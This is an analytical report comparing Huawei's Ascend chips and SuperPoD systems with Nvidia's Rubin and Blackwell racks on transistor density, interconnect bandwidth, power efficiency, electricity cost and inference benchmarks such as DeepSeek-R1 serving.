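That product is the Kirin 9050 Pro, a phone chip that Huawei launched on 7 September, as TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026) reports. He's paper claims that it has 54% more transistors per square millimetre of footprint than the previous year's flagship, 41% better power efficiency in the main processor core and a 13% higher clock speed. Only the top model in the Mate 90 range has the chip so far, according to Chu (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*.

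A teardown supports much of this but shows a less uniform design than the name suggests. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the upper die, apparently made on N+3, has most of the main core's execution units. The lower die, apparently made on the older N+2, has the caches and the input and output circuits. Most major blocks still span both dies, and the vertical connections for power and signals take up about 8% of the lower die.

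### Huawei's density figures

Huawei says folding raised density from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre, which looks better than N3P's 224 million. The two companies' figures use different scales, however. Huawei counts two transistors for each gate position in a standard cell. With the dimensions that Ahmad and Wagner measured on the unfolded Kirin 9030, this gives

2 ÷ (57 nm × 228 nm) ≈ 154 million per mm².

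Huawei's 155 million and SemiAnalysis's 113 million are figures for the same process. SemiAnalysis's number is lower and more realistic because it uses a weighted mix of simple and complex circuits. On that scale, the folded chip's 238 million becomes about 174 million.

The same correction applies to Huawei's targets. Huawei (2026) expects its high-end chips to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. Ahmad and Wagner convert Huawei's roadmap to densities of 215 million in 2030 and 295 million in 2031, counting every layer. They calculate that AMD's MI450X, which stacks a 2 nm-class die on a 3 nm-class one, would reach 460 million in 2026 by the same count.

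Huawei has made a real engineering advance by splitting a single block between layers, which needs much denser connections and new design software. Earlier products mostly stacked whole blocks, such as a cache, on top of one another. Stacking in general is not new, and some experts doubt that Huawei's approach is either. Hutcheson (2026), in *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law*, wrote for the analysis firm TechInsights that "there's little new here". Nvidia and TSMC said the industry had used this kind of stacking for a decade, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei's Chip Design Vision Faces Reality Check* (2026). TSMC has mass-produced a similar technology since 2022. Other companies with better manufacturing processes can also adopt Huawei's approach.

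### From a phone to an Ascend

Huawei plans to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip for the first time around 2030, in the 990. Until then, according to He's paper, Huawei's AI chips will rely on dies placed side by side and on coarser forms of stacking. The 950, 960 and 970 will therefore not benefit from LogicFolding.

Yield is one reason to wait. If Huawei bonds two untested dies, the stack works only if both do, so the yield is squared. With the defect density used earlier, 49% of stacks made from 137 mm² dies would work, compared with 12% for 400 mm² dies and under 2% for 800 mm². Testing the dies first would avoid most of this loss, but Huawei bonds whole wafers, so it can't choose which dies to pair.

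Export controls may explain that choice. An expert quoted in TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* says the controls restrict the machines that place individual dies, but Epoch AI lists those machines as uncontrolled. He's paper claims a yield of nearly 100% with spare connections, but this figure appears to describe the bonding step, not the dies.

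The other reason is heat, which has to escape from one layer of a stack through the other. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 W, while an Ascend draws hundreds. In September Huawei published measurements to address this concern. TrendForce reports that, at equal performance, the folded phone chip's AI processor used 66% less power than its predecessor, the graphics processor 58% less and the main core 41% less.

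Most of the AI processor's saving probably comes from running slowly. Its clock speed fell by 63%, so to keep the same output it must do 1 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 2.7 times as many operations per cycle. The slower clock let Huawei lower the voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 V. Switching power rises with the square of the voltage, so for the same output this change alone would cut power to

(0.55 ÷ 0.85)² ≈ 42%

of its former level, a saving of 58%. Shorter wires and other improvements would account for the rest. An Ascend that used its second layer in this way would be more efficient, but no faster. He accepts part of this point, noting that if designers spend all the time saved on higher clock speeds, power use could rise.

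Huawei is already making test chips with pads 1 micrometre apart, and expects to spend three to five years on problems such as warped wafers and alignment. It also has to pay for a second layer of silicon, because folding shrinks a chip's footprint but not the wafer area it needs.

### Nvidia's stacking in 2028

Nvidia's Feynman will reportedly stack logic two years before the Ascend 990 does. The Ascend 970 would have about 137 million transistors per square millimetre in its single layer, while Epoch AI expects more than 500 million from Feynman's two layers. Nvidia's transistor density would then rise from 2 times Huawei's in 2026 to about 3.6 times in 2028, before counting any difference in package size. If the 990 reaches the density that SemiAnalysis derives from Huawei's phone-chip roadmap for 2030, it will roughly match the density of N3P, the process used for Rubin.

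The 3.6 figure may overstate the effect on speed. Nvidia could make Feynman's lower layer on an older process, as AMD does, or use it mainly for cache and connections. Nvidia also has to cool a much hotter chip than Huawei's phone processor, since Rubin already draws around 2,000 W with a single layer of logic. Nvidia hasn't published any measurements from a stacked Feynman.

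## Huawei's SuperPoDs against Nvidia's racks

Huawei makes up for slower chips by joining more of them into one machine. The 8,192-chip Atlas 950 SuperPoD it announced in 2025 would have about 6.5 times the compute of Nvidia's Rubin rack. But the largest version on Huawei's product page has 1,024 chips and about three quarters of that rack's compute.

### The case for joining weaker chips

A large model has to be divided among many chips, which spend part of their time waiting for each other's results. Chinese clusters have usually joined servers of eight accelerators through an ordinary network. Huawei says communication takes up more than 40% of training time in such clusters, according to 财经网. If a faster network removes most of the waiting, each slow chip does more useful work. Xu said Huawei began developing such a network, UnifiedBus, in 2019 because it had no access to advanced process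 nodes.

Huawei has already used this approach to beat an Nvidia rack, at least on paper. CloudMatrix 384, which Huawei launched in March 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910Cs and reaches 300 PFLOPS at FP16. Nvidia's Blackwell rack has 72 chips at about 2.5 PFLOPS each, or 180 PFLOPS in total. Each Ascend is about a third as fast as a Blackwell, but Huawei's system has 5.3 times as many chips, so it is 1.7 times as fast overall. However, it fills 16 racks, and a single Rubin rack now reaches 288 PFLOPS.

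The table compares complete systems. Link bandwidth is the sum over all chips and counts both directions. "Est." marks figures calculated from earlier estimates of chip speed or memory. The Rubin Ultra rows assume the two-die chip, and their memory figures range from the smallest version Nvidia has reportedly tested to the 1 TB it announced.

| System | Chips | FP8, EFLOPS | FP4, EFLOPS | HBM, TB | Links, TB/s | Cabinets | Date |
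|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | – | – | 49 | 300 | 16 | March 2025 |
| Atlas 950, as listed | 1,024 | 0.94 | 1.8 | 98 | 1,720 | 20 | shown July 2026 |
| Atlas 950, 2025 plan | 8,192 | 8 | 16 | 1,152 | 16,300 | 160 | Q4 2026 |
| Atlas 960E | 4,096 | 8 | 16 | about 1,000 | not given | not given | Q3 or Q4 2027 |
| Atlas 960, 2025 plan | 15,488 | 30 | 60 | 4,460 | 34,000 | 220 | Q4 2027 |
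| Blackwell NVL72 (B300) | 72 | 0.36 (est.) | 1.1 (est.) | 21 | 130 | 1 | on sale |
| Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 1.26 | 2.5 | 21 | 216 | 1 | shipped by October 2026 |
| Rubin Ultra, Kyber rack | 144 | 2.5 (est.) | 5 (est.) | 28–144 (est.) | 520 | 1 | reportedly 2028 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 576 | 10 (est.) | 20 (est.) | 111–576 (est.) | 2,100 (est.) | 8 | 2028, in small numbers |
| Feynman NVL1152 | 1,152 | 45–70 (est.) | 90–140 (est.) | not given | not given | 8 | 2028 |

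### Xu's comparison with the NVL144

In 2025 Xu compared the planned Atlas 950 with the Rubin rack, which Nvidia then called the NVL144. He said Huawei's system would have 6.7 times the computing power, 15 times the memory and 62 times the link bandwidth. The next table repeats the comparison using Rubin's final specification, first for the system Xu described and then for the one Huawei lists.

| | Xu's ratio, 2025 | 8,192 chips | 1,024 chips |
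|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 56.8× (Nvidia's dies) | 114× | 14× |
| FP8 compute | 6.7× | 6.5× | 0.75× |
| HBM capacity | 15× | 56× | 4.7× |
| Memory bandwidth | not given | 23× | 2.9× |
| Link bandwidth | 62× | 75× | 8× |

Xu's ratio of 6.7 was fair for FP8. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* put the Nvidia rack at 1.2 EFLOPS, and Huawei's 8 EFLOPS is 6.7 times that. The FP4 ratio is similar, at 6.5, when dense speeds are used. The same article's FP4 figure for Nvidia, 3.6 EFLOPS, gives a ratio of only 4.4 because it works out to 50 PFLOPS per package, which Nvidia now labels as the sparse speed.

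Huawei's lead in HBM is larger than the 15-fold memory advantage Xu claimed. That ratio implies about 77 TB for the Nvidia rack, but the rack's 72 chips have only 21 TB of HBM. Xu probably included the memory attached to Nvidia's CPUs, while his 1,152 TB for Huawei covers only the HBM on 8,192 Ascends.

Huawei would need a great deal of hardware for its 6.5-fold lead. With 114 times as many packages, each provides 1 PFLOPS at FP8 against Rubin's 17.5. The difference per cabinet is larger still:

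Atlas 950: 8,192 PFLOPS ÷ 160 cabinets ≈ 51 PFLOPS

Rubin NVL72: 1,260 PFLOPS in one rack, about 25 times as much.

Of the 160 cabinets, 32 hold only network equipment. Excluding them lowers the ratio to about 20, but Nvidia's rack includes its own switches, so 25 is the fairer figure. In *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn’t so super*, Peddie made a similar point by comparing the 160 cabinets with five Nvidia racks that have slightly more FP4 compute. He used Nvidia's sparse speed. At dense speed, the comparison would need seven racks, with 504 chips in total.

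Xu also said the Atlas 950 would beat the NVL576 "on all fronts", but he was referring to the Kyber rack, which had that name at the time. The name now refers to a 576-package system that would reach about 10 EFLOPS at FP8 even with two-die chips. That system would beat the planned Atlas 950 on compute, though not on memory or links.

At 1,024 chips, the Atlas 950 has less FP8 and FP4 compute than a Rubin rack. It still has a clear lead in memory and links, and it also leads at FP16, with 498 PFLOPS against 288. A customer that trains at 16 bits, or whose work depends on memory bandwidth, could get more from one SuperPoD than from one Nvidia rack.

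### How the networks carry data

Nvidia's network, NVLink, connects every chip to switches inside the rack. According to Epoch AI, all 72 chips in a Blackwell rack can send and receive at their full 0.9 TB/s at once, whichever chips they are communicating with. Engineers call such a network non-blocking, so software doesn't have to account for which chip in the rack holds which part of a model.

Traffic between Nvidia's racks goes through a separate network at 0.1 TB/s per chip, a ninth of the speed inside a rack, so Nvidia relies on software to keep the heaviest communication within each rack.

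Nvidia's racks are small partly because NVLink runs over copper. Its electrical signals weaken beyond about a metre, according to 陶 (2026) in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT168. Huawei uses electrical links inside a cabinet and optical ones between cabinets. Xu claimed the optical links reach more than 200 metres, with a delay of 2.1 microseconds.

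CloudMatrix 384 is also non-blocking, at 0.4 TB/s per chip across all 16 racks. Epoch AI says Huawei cannot keep this up for thousands of chips, so the Atlas 950 uses a design called UB-Mesh, which has three levels:

1. A cabinet joins 64 chips.
2. Sixteen cabinets form a pod of 1,024 chips.
3. Another layer of switches joins eight pods, for 8,192 chips.

Neighbouring chips have the shortest and fastest connections. Data for a distant chip passes through links that many other chips share, any of which can become congested.

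Huawei advertises 2 TB/s per chip, or 1 TB/s in each direction. A chip can put data into the network at that rate, but the data won't necessarily reach a given chip as fast. For example, Lockwood, whose notes on the Ascend line collect Huawei's specifications, describes a group of four Atlas 350 cards in which each has one direct link to each of the others. A card can send about 159 GB/s in total, but only 53 GB/s directly to any one neighbour.

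### The missing bandwidth figure

To judge a network with levels, we need its bisection bandwidth. Divide the chips into two equal halves and let one half send as much as it can to the other. The rate at which the data gets across is the bisection bandwidth. In a non-blocking Rubin rack it would be

36 chips × 1.5 TB/s = 54 TB/s.

The 8,192-chip Atlas 950 would reach about 4,100 TB/s if it were non-blocking too. Huawei hasn't published the actual figure, and it can't be derived from the company's total of 16.3 PB/s. That total is each chip's 2 TB/s multiplied by 8,192, so it would be the same even if the top layer of switches could carry only a tenth of the traffic.

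Having only a tenth of a non-blocking network's capacity between the two halves of the system would slow some programs a lot. Suppose every chip calculates for 5 ms and then sends 1 GB to a partner in the other half. The transfer takes 1 ms on a non-blocking network, so the chips wait for 17% of the time. With a quarter of the capacity, the transfer takes 4 ms and the chips wait for 44% of the time. With a tenth, they wait for two thirds of the time. Programmers can hide some of the delay by sending data while the chips calculate, but only if the calculation lasts long enough.

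Huawei does have some bandwidth to spare, because slower chips produce results more slowly. In the listed Atlas 950, each chip can send 0.84 TB/s for 0.919 PFLOPS of FP8 compute, while a Rubin chip can send 1.5 TB/s for 17.5 PFLOPS:

Atlas 950: 0.84 ÷ 0.919 ≈ 0.91 TB/s per PFLOPS

Rubin: 1.5 ÷ 17.5 ≈ 0.086 TB/s per PFLOPS.

Huawei's chips have about 11 times as much link bandwidth per unit of compute as Rubin. But it takes 19 of them to match one Rubin, and splitting a job across more chips creates more traffic. With the simplest way of splitting a layer, each chip receives the same amount of data however many chips share the work, so 19 times as many chips create 19 times as much traffic. This more than cancels the bandwidth advantage.

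A better method arranges the chips in a square grid and has each one exchange data only along its row and column. Total traffic then grows with the square root of the number of chips, or about 4.4-fold, and Huawei keeps a roughly 2.4-fold advantage. On that estimate, the upper levels of its network could run at roughly 40% of the speed at which chips send data and still serve each unit of compute as well as a Rubin rack does. Checking whether they run that fast would require the bisection bandwidth.

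### Why mixture-of-experts models suit large domains

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Wide expert parallelism spreads the experts over hundreds of chips, so each chip stores and runs only a few. Epoch AI singles it out as a workload that could benefit from Huawei's large systems. The chips must exchange messages at every layer, but the messages are tiny. Epoch AI cites a Huawei figure that 96% are two bytes long. Speed then depends more on how quickly a chip can send and receive messages than on the bandwidth of its links.

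Take a model with 10 trillion one-byte weights, or 10 TB, serving enough users that every expert is busy. To produce the next token for each user, the system has to read all 10 TB:

Rubin NVL72: 10 TB ÷ 1,400 TB/s ≈ 7.1 ms

Atlas 950 with 1,024 chips: 10 TB ÷ 4,096 TB/s ≈ 2.4 ms.

The SuperPoD could therefore generate text for each user almost three times as fast, as long as messages between chips arrive promptly. If the model has 100 layers and each needs one round trip between chips, Huawei's stated round-trip time of 3 microseconds adds 0.3 ms to each token. If congestion raised the round trip to 50 microseconds, it would add 5 ms, enough to erase the lead if the Nvidia rack had no delays of its own. With enough users, arithmetic speed becomes the limit, and the Nvidia rack is a third faster.

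Huawei gets this lead by using 14 times as many chips, and many customers may not want a machine that large. *From chips to systems*, Zhou and She's article for the Chinese news outlet Jiemian, reports that most such systems in China have fewer than 100 accelerators. Peng Li, a co-founder of the chip company MetaX, told Jiemian that 64 were enough for many current models and that larger systems could add unnecessary cost. MetaX sells a 64-chip cabinet, so she has an interest in saying so, but Nvidia's choice of 72 chips is consistent with her view.

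### Huawei's utilisation claims

Huawei has given two figures for how much its network raises utilisation in training. Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into the model's calculations. 李 reports that Yang Chaobin, a Huawei executive, claimed UnifiedBus raises utilisation in a cluster of 100,000 chips from 20% to 35%, a factor of 1.75. Wang gave a factor of 2.75 for a cluster of the same size made of SuperPoDs with about 4,000 chips each, compared with one made of eight-chip servers. His figure comes from a simulation by a Huawei laboratory.

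These can be checked against Huawei's own statement that communication takes more than 40% of training time. If a perfect network removed a 40% share completely, training would speed up by

1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67.

A factor of 1.75 requires communication to take at least 43% of the time at first, and a factor of 2.75 requires at least 64%. Huawei said "more than" 40%, so both are possible. But Yang's 1.75 requires nearly all the waiting to disappear if the starting share is close to 40%, and Wang's 2.75 requires a much higher starting share. The 2.75 probably reflects an unusually poor baseline or includes gains from outside the network.

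UnifiedBus is also less unified than its name implies. Huawei presents it as a single protocol for processors, memory and storage, which avoids translating data between formats. Epoch AI notes that Huawei still uses different links and switches at different distances, and that its current systems keep separate networks for some traffic. Giving all the memory one set of addresses makes programming easier, but distant memory is still slower to reach.

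### Near-packaged optics

Optical links between cabinets need parts that turn electrical signals into light and back, usually housed in plug-in modules at the edge of the equipment. Near-packaged optics places these parts a few centimetres from the processor, so the signal travels a shorter distance through copper. *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, says this lowers power use and delay and simplifies wiring and cooling.

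Huawei's version, Hi-ONE, carries 7.2 terabits a second, as much as nine ordinary 800-gigabit modules. Huawei says in its release, carried by newswit, that 5,500 of them replace 48,000 modules in the Atlas 960E and save more than 550 kilowatts. The capacities match:

5,500 × 7.2 = 39,600 terabits a second

48,000 × 0.8 = 38,400 terabits a second.

TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) gives 40,000 modules instead, but 48,000 is more likely to be right because 40,000 would provide only 32,000 terabits a second.

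Fewer parts should also mean fewer failures, which matter more as systems grow. 陶 cites the training of Meta's Llama 3.1, which stopped 419 times in 54 days on a cluster of 16,000 chips. At the same rate per chip, a 4,096-chip system would stop about twice a day. Huawei says Hi-ONE doubles the time the Atlas 960E runs without a fault and makes the system available 99.8% of the time, which would still leave about 18 hours of downtime a year. The number of optical parts falls almost ninefold but fault-free time only doubles, so probably either most of the remaining faults come from other components or each Hi-ONE fails more often than the module it replaces.

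The 960E's bisection bandwidth can't be calculated from its optics either. Their capacity is about 1.2 TB/s per chip in each direction, slightly more than the 1.1 TB/s that Huawei planned for each 960. The optical links could carry all of a chip's traffic if all the Hi-ONEs sit beside processors, but only about half if half of them sit at the switches, and the rest of the traffic would have to stay on short copper links.

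### From 8,192 chips to 1,024, and from 15,488 to 4,096

In its early 2026 release for the MWC trade show in Barcelona, Huawei was still advertising the full-size Atlas 950, which connects up to 8,192 chips. The physical system it showed in Shanghai in July had 1,024. 凤凰网科技's *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026，1024卡集群部署* (2026) describes 16 compute cabinets and still gives 8,192 chips as the maximum. Zhou and She saw 20 cabinets, so four probably held network equipment, which would be the same proportion as in the 160-cabinet plan.

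Later descriptions omit the 8,192-chip figure. Huawei's undated product page lists only 64-chip and 1,024-chip versions. In September, 董 and 白 wrote that the maximum had risen from 1,024 chips in the previous generation to 4,096 in the new one, which rules out an 8,192-chip Atlas 950.

The 1,024-chip system is one pod of the UB-Mesh design, without the top layer of switches that would join eight pods. According to Lockwood, Huawei's architecture white paper still lists 8,192 chips as the maximum that the Ascend 950 supports. Huawei could build this larger version for a special customer, but there is no good evidence that it has built one or now offers it for sale.

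The change for the 960 looks more definite. According to Huawei's September release, one Atlas 960E can grow to 4,096 chips, and customers who want more have to connect several into a cluster. *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD* (Jin, 2026), published on the Russian hardware site iXBT on the day of the launch, still gave 15,488 chips, 220 racks and 2,200 square metres. All three numbers match Xu's from 2025, so they probably repeat the old plan. Huawei could still add a larger model, since it has not publicly cancelled the 15,488-chip version, but the 4,096-chip system is the one to use in any comparison for 2027.

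Clusters don't replace the missing SuperPoDs. Huawei says its new network can join 512,000 chips with two layers of switches, or a million with several such networks side by side. In a press session in September 2026, Xu and Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon, discussed a cluster of 256,000 chips that Huawei was deploying and testing. Xu had planned one twice that size for late 2026. Nvidia's customers also join many racks into clusters, so the number of chips in a cluster is weak evidence of which company has the larger scale-up domain.

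The smaller Atlas 960E still has as much compute as the Atlas 950 that Xu promised, with half as many chips. It would have 6.5 times the compute of a Rubin rack, close to his original ratio. Since Huawei describes the 960E as fully liquid-cooled, it should go on sale in the third or fourth quarter of 2027, three or four quarters after Xu's date for the Atlas 950.

Nvidia's larger racks would then reduce Huawei's lead. The 960E would have 3.3 times the compute of a Kyber rack with two-die Rubin Ultras, reportedly delayed to 2028. If Nvidia builds the NVL1152 and Feynman is as fast as the earlier estimates suggest, that system would have 5 to 9 times the compute of a 960E. It would also have more compute than the abandoned 15,488-chip design, with less than a thirteenth as many chips.

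## Power efficiency and performance on real workloads

Huawei's 2025 systems needed about 2.3 to 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same number of 16-bit operations, and its 2026 chips probably need around seven times as much for 8-bit and 4-bit operations. The gap in achieved speed is less certain. With well-tuned software, Ascend chips can use about as large a share of their peak speed as Nvidia's when running a finished model, but there is much less evidence of this for training a new one.

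### The 2025 systems

The most complete comparison of power use is SemiAnalysis's *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), published in April. It compares Huawei's system of 384 Ascend 910Cs with the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's first Blackwell rack. The amounts below come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, which printed SemiAnalysis's figures with slightly different ratios.

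| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio, Tom's Hardware | Ratio, Patel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9× | 4.1× |
| Power per TFLOPS at 16 bits | 1.87 W | 0.81 W | 2.3× | 2.5× |
| Power per TB/s of memory bandwidth | 455 W | 252 W | 1.8× | 1.9× |
| Power per TB of memory | 11.4 kW | 10.5 kW | 1.1× | 1.2× |

The ratios differ only because the two articles' power totals differ slightly. Both totals are budgeted rather than measured, so a 5% difference hardly matters.

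Huawei's system uses less power per chip than Nvidia's, at about 1,460 W against 2,010 W, including each chip's share of the network. But each 910C is only a third as fast as a Blackwell. Huawei also connects its chips with 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per chip, while Nvidia's rack uses copper. Both systems use nearly the same power per unit of memory capacity, so a customer who mainly needs room for a large model loses little power efficiency by choosing Huawei.

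### The Ascend 950 against Rubin

The only published wattage for Huawei's 2026 generation is for the Atlas 350, a card with one 28-core Ascend 950PR. Huawei rates the card at under 600 W. The table compares it with Rubin at 1,800 W, the lower of the two default settings SemiAnalysis reported.

| Per watt | Atlas 350 | Rubin | Rubin's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 2.6 TFLOPS | 19.4 TFLOPS | 7.5× |
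| FP8 | 1.3 TFLOPS | 9.7 TFLOPS | 7.3× |
| FP16 | 0.7 TFLOPS | 2.2 TFLOPS | 3.1× |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.3 GB/s | 10.7 GB/s | 4.6× |

At Rubin's 2,300 W setting, its FP4 advantage would fall to 5.8 times per watt, or slightly more if the chip also runs faster. The comparison slightly understates Huawei's efficiency, because the 600 W figure is a maximum and covers the whole card, but the gap is still large. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 W, so at FP8 that 2022 chip delivers about twice as much compute per watt as Huawei's 2026 card.

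The bandwidth row reflects the 950PR's low-cost memory. If a 950DT drew the same 600 W, it would provide 6.7 GB/s per watt, and Rubin's advantage would shrink to 1.6 times.

Idle chips also use a lot of power. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) tested a 950PR whose own power reading was 203 W with no program running. If a chip worked at 600 W half the time and waited for data at 203 W the other half, it would average about 400 W but do half the work of a chip that never waits, so it would use about a third more energy per operation.

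### Nvidia's claim of 5.4 times Blackwell

Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt. Epoch AI repeats the figure without saying what work it refers to, but peak speeds alone can't explain it. Nvidia's plan for a 100-megawatt site allows 2,500 W per Rubin. For the B200, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, give about 2,170 W on the same basis, including cooling and other overheads. At FP4 that works out to

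Rubin: 35,000 TFLOPS ÷ 2,500 W = 14 TFLOPS per watt

Blackwell: 10,000 TFLOPS ÷ 2,170 W ≈ 4.6 TFLOPS per watt,

a gain of about 3. Using Rubin's sparse speed of 50 PFLOPS raises it to 4.3, still short of the claim.

The rest probably comes from a particular workload, where faster memory, faster links and newer software also count. Shan and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4, a large Chinese model, on B200s from its release in late April 2026. By 5 June, software alone had raised output at a fixed speed per user from 300,000 tokens a second per megawatt to nearly 500,000. Combined with a threefold hardware gain, a software gain of that size would give about a fivefold improvement. Multiplying Nvidia's 5.4 by an older peak-speed gap therefore wouldn't give Rubin's lead over Huawei.

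### The 950DT, 960 and 970

Huawei has disclosed very little about the power use of its other new chips. The roadmap in Huawei's *AI Full Stack Redefined*, a slide deck from April 2026, gives dates and number formats but no wattages. The slides describe the Atlas 950 SuperPoD as intended for liquid-cooled data centres and the smaller Atlas 850E as intended for air-cooled ones.

A rough estimate is possible if power rises in line with FP8 speed from the Atlas 350's 600 W:

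950DT, fastest grade: 600 × 1,034 ÷ 804 ≈ 770 W

960DT: 600 × 2,000 ÷ 804 ≈ 1,500 W

970, at the revised goal of 3.6 PFLOPS: 600 × 3,600 ÷ 804 ≈ 2,700 W.

The 970 will probably need less than this, because SMIC's newer process should reduce the energy per operation. The 960 uses the same process as the 950, so any such reduction has to come from better circuit design. If Huawei doubles the 960DT's speed mainly by using twice as much silicon, Rubin's lead in speed will halve, but its lead in performance per watt will remain around sevenfold.

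Huawei can also save power outside the chip. Its claimed saving from the Atlas 960E's new optics comes to about 134 W per chip, less than a tenth of the 960DT's estimated power.

Gerke reports in *Huawei Ascend 950DT* that DeepSeek is planning a gigawatt-scale cluster of 950DTs. That figure isn't enough to work out the chip's power use either. Dividing a gigawatt by the 160,000 chips in DeepSeek's known plan gives more than 6 kW per chip, so the two figures probably describe different stages of construction.

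### What the extra electricity costs

Take Nvidia's 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubins, which has a peak of 700 EFLOPS at FP8. Matching it would take about 871,000 Atlas 350 cards, and the cards alone would draw 520 MW. If cooling, networking and the rest add 40%, as they do in Nvidia's figures, the Huawei site needs roughly 725 MW. The extra electricity over a year is

625 MW × 8,760 hours ≈ 5.5 TWh.

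Tom's Hardware reports that electricity in some regions of China cost as little as $56 per MWh in 2025, compared with an average of $90.70 in 2022. At $56, the extra power would cost about $310 million a year.

Electricity would cost a lot, but far less than the hardware. At Epoch AI's rough price of $20,000 per 950DT, 871,000 chips would cost $17 billion, and four years of electricity for the whole site would add about 8%. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950*, reports that DeepSeek earned about ¥118 per card per hour over two hours on 1 December. A card that draws 830 W with overheads uses about a third of a yuan's worth of electricity an hour. Two hours can't represent a whole year, but even a tenth of that revenue would cover the power bill many times over.

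Patel and colleagues go further and argue that China has no power constraint, only a shortage of chips. They note that since about 2011 China has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid has. This is mostly right for Huawei's Chinese customers, because most of them can't get Rubins and would run out of Ascends before they ran out of power. The 871,000 cards in the example already exceed the 750,000 units of the 950 series that Huawei reportedly aimed to ship in 2026. Cheap electricity still doesn't make up for Ascend's lower efficiency, since Nvidia's customers would have to pay about $400 per MWh before their power cost as much per operation as it does for Huawei's.

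The argument is weaker for any single site, which still needs a grid connection and cooling for seven times the power. It is also weaker in foreign markets where electricity costs more and customers may be able to choose Nvidia.

### Serving DeepSeek-R1 on the 910C

The most detailed test of an Ascend system comes from Huawei itself. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes running DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, on 256 Ascend 910C chips. Prefill used 96 chips, in six groups of 16, and decode used the other 160. Each chip has two dies, and each of the 320 decode dies held a single expert.

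The comparison figures for the H100 come from SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, and those for the H800 come from DeepSeek. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. All figures are in tokens per second per chip.

| | Ascend 910C | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, ordinary load | 5,655 | 6,288 | 4,026 |
| Prefill, perfectly or nearly balanced load | 6,688 | 7,417 | 7,839 |
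| Decode, about 50 ms per token | 1,943 | 2,172 | 1,850–2,325 |

The paper's headline prefill figure of 6,688 is a projection that assumes every expert gets an equal share of the work. The ordinary result was 5,655. In all three rows, the 910C reaches about 90% of the H100's speed.

The 910C performed better than its peak speed would suggest. Zuo and colleagues converted the model to 8-bit integers, which the chip can process at about 1,500 trillion operations a second, or 76% of the H100's FP8 speed, and found almost no loss of accuracy on 16 benchmarks. Huawei's own routines for matrix multiplication reached 77% to 83% of peak speed. Its routine for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, reached 65%, against 67% for DeepSeek's version on an H800.

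Huawei emphasises tokens per TFLOPS, a measure on which the 910C beats the H100 by 18% in prefill and 17% in decode. The prefill result is better evidence of good software than the decode result. Decode depends mostly on memory bandwidth, and the 910C has about 26% more bandwidth than the H100 for each unit of 8-bit compute, so we would expect a decode lead larger than 17% from the hardware alone.

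The comparison also calls for caution because Huawei and its partner SiliconFlow tuned their system for this one model and compared it with results that other teams had published under different conditions. In decode, each 910C served 96 users at once and each H100 served 128. None of the Nvidia results came from a Blackwell rack, which was the competing product by then. Tom's Hardware quotes a Huawei scientist as saying the paper's aim was "to build confidence within the domestic technology ecosystem".

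Answering each user faster lowers a chip's total throughput. When Zuo and colleagues cut the latency limit from 50 to 15 ms per token, each chip could serve only eight users at once, and its output fell from 1,943 to 538 tokens a second.

In early 2025, DeepSeek's own researchers reportedly rated the 910C lower, at 60% of an H100's performance for inference. The 910C's peak 16-bit speed is about 80% of an H100's, so on that estimate it achieved only three quarters as large a share of its peak speed as the H100 did. With Huawei's tuning, it achieved about 1.2 times as large a share. If the same range applied to the Ascend 950 and Rubin, the 17.5-fold gap in peak speed would become a 15- to 23-fold gap on work limited by arithmetic.

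Huawei's white paper lists the 32-core 950PR at 919 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second, 39% below the older 910C. An operator that already runs its models in 8-bit integers, as in the test, would lose prefill speed by upgrading unless it also moved to FP4.

### Tests on the Ascend 950

Huawei has marketed the Atlas 350 by comparing it with the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. According to TrendForce, Huawei claims 2.8 times the H20's computing power but at most a 60% gain in generating images and other media. The H20 has 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, compared with 1.4 TB/s for the Atlas 350, so it should still be faster at decode. domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China's AI race* cites a Reuters report that the 950PR clearly beats the H20 but trails the H200.

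The 950DT's first big test was DeepSeek V4. Shan and colleagues found that only Huawei and Nvidia had working, optimised software for the model on the day of its release. A year earlier, only Nvidia had it for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek used Ascends for part of its public service from the start. The South China Morning Post reported DeepSeek's warning that V4 would have throughput problems until more Ascend 950s arrived in the second half of the year.

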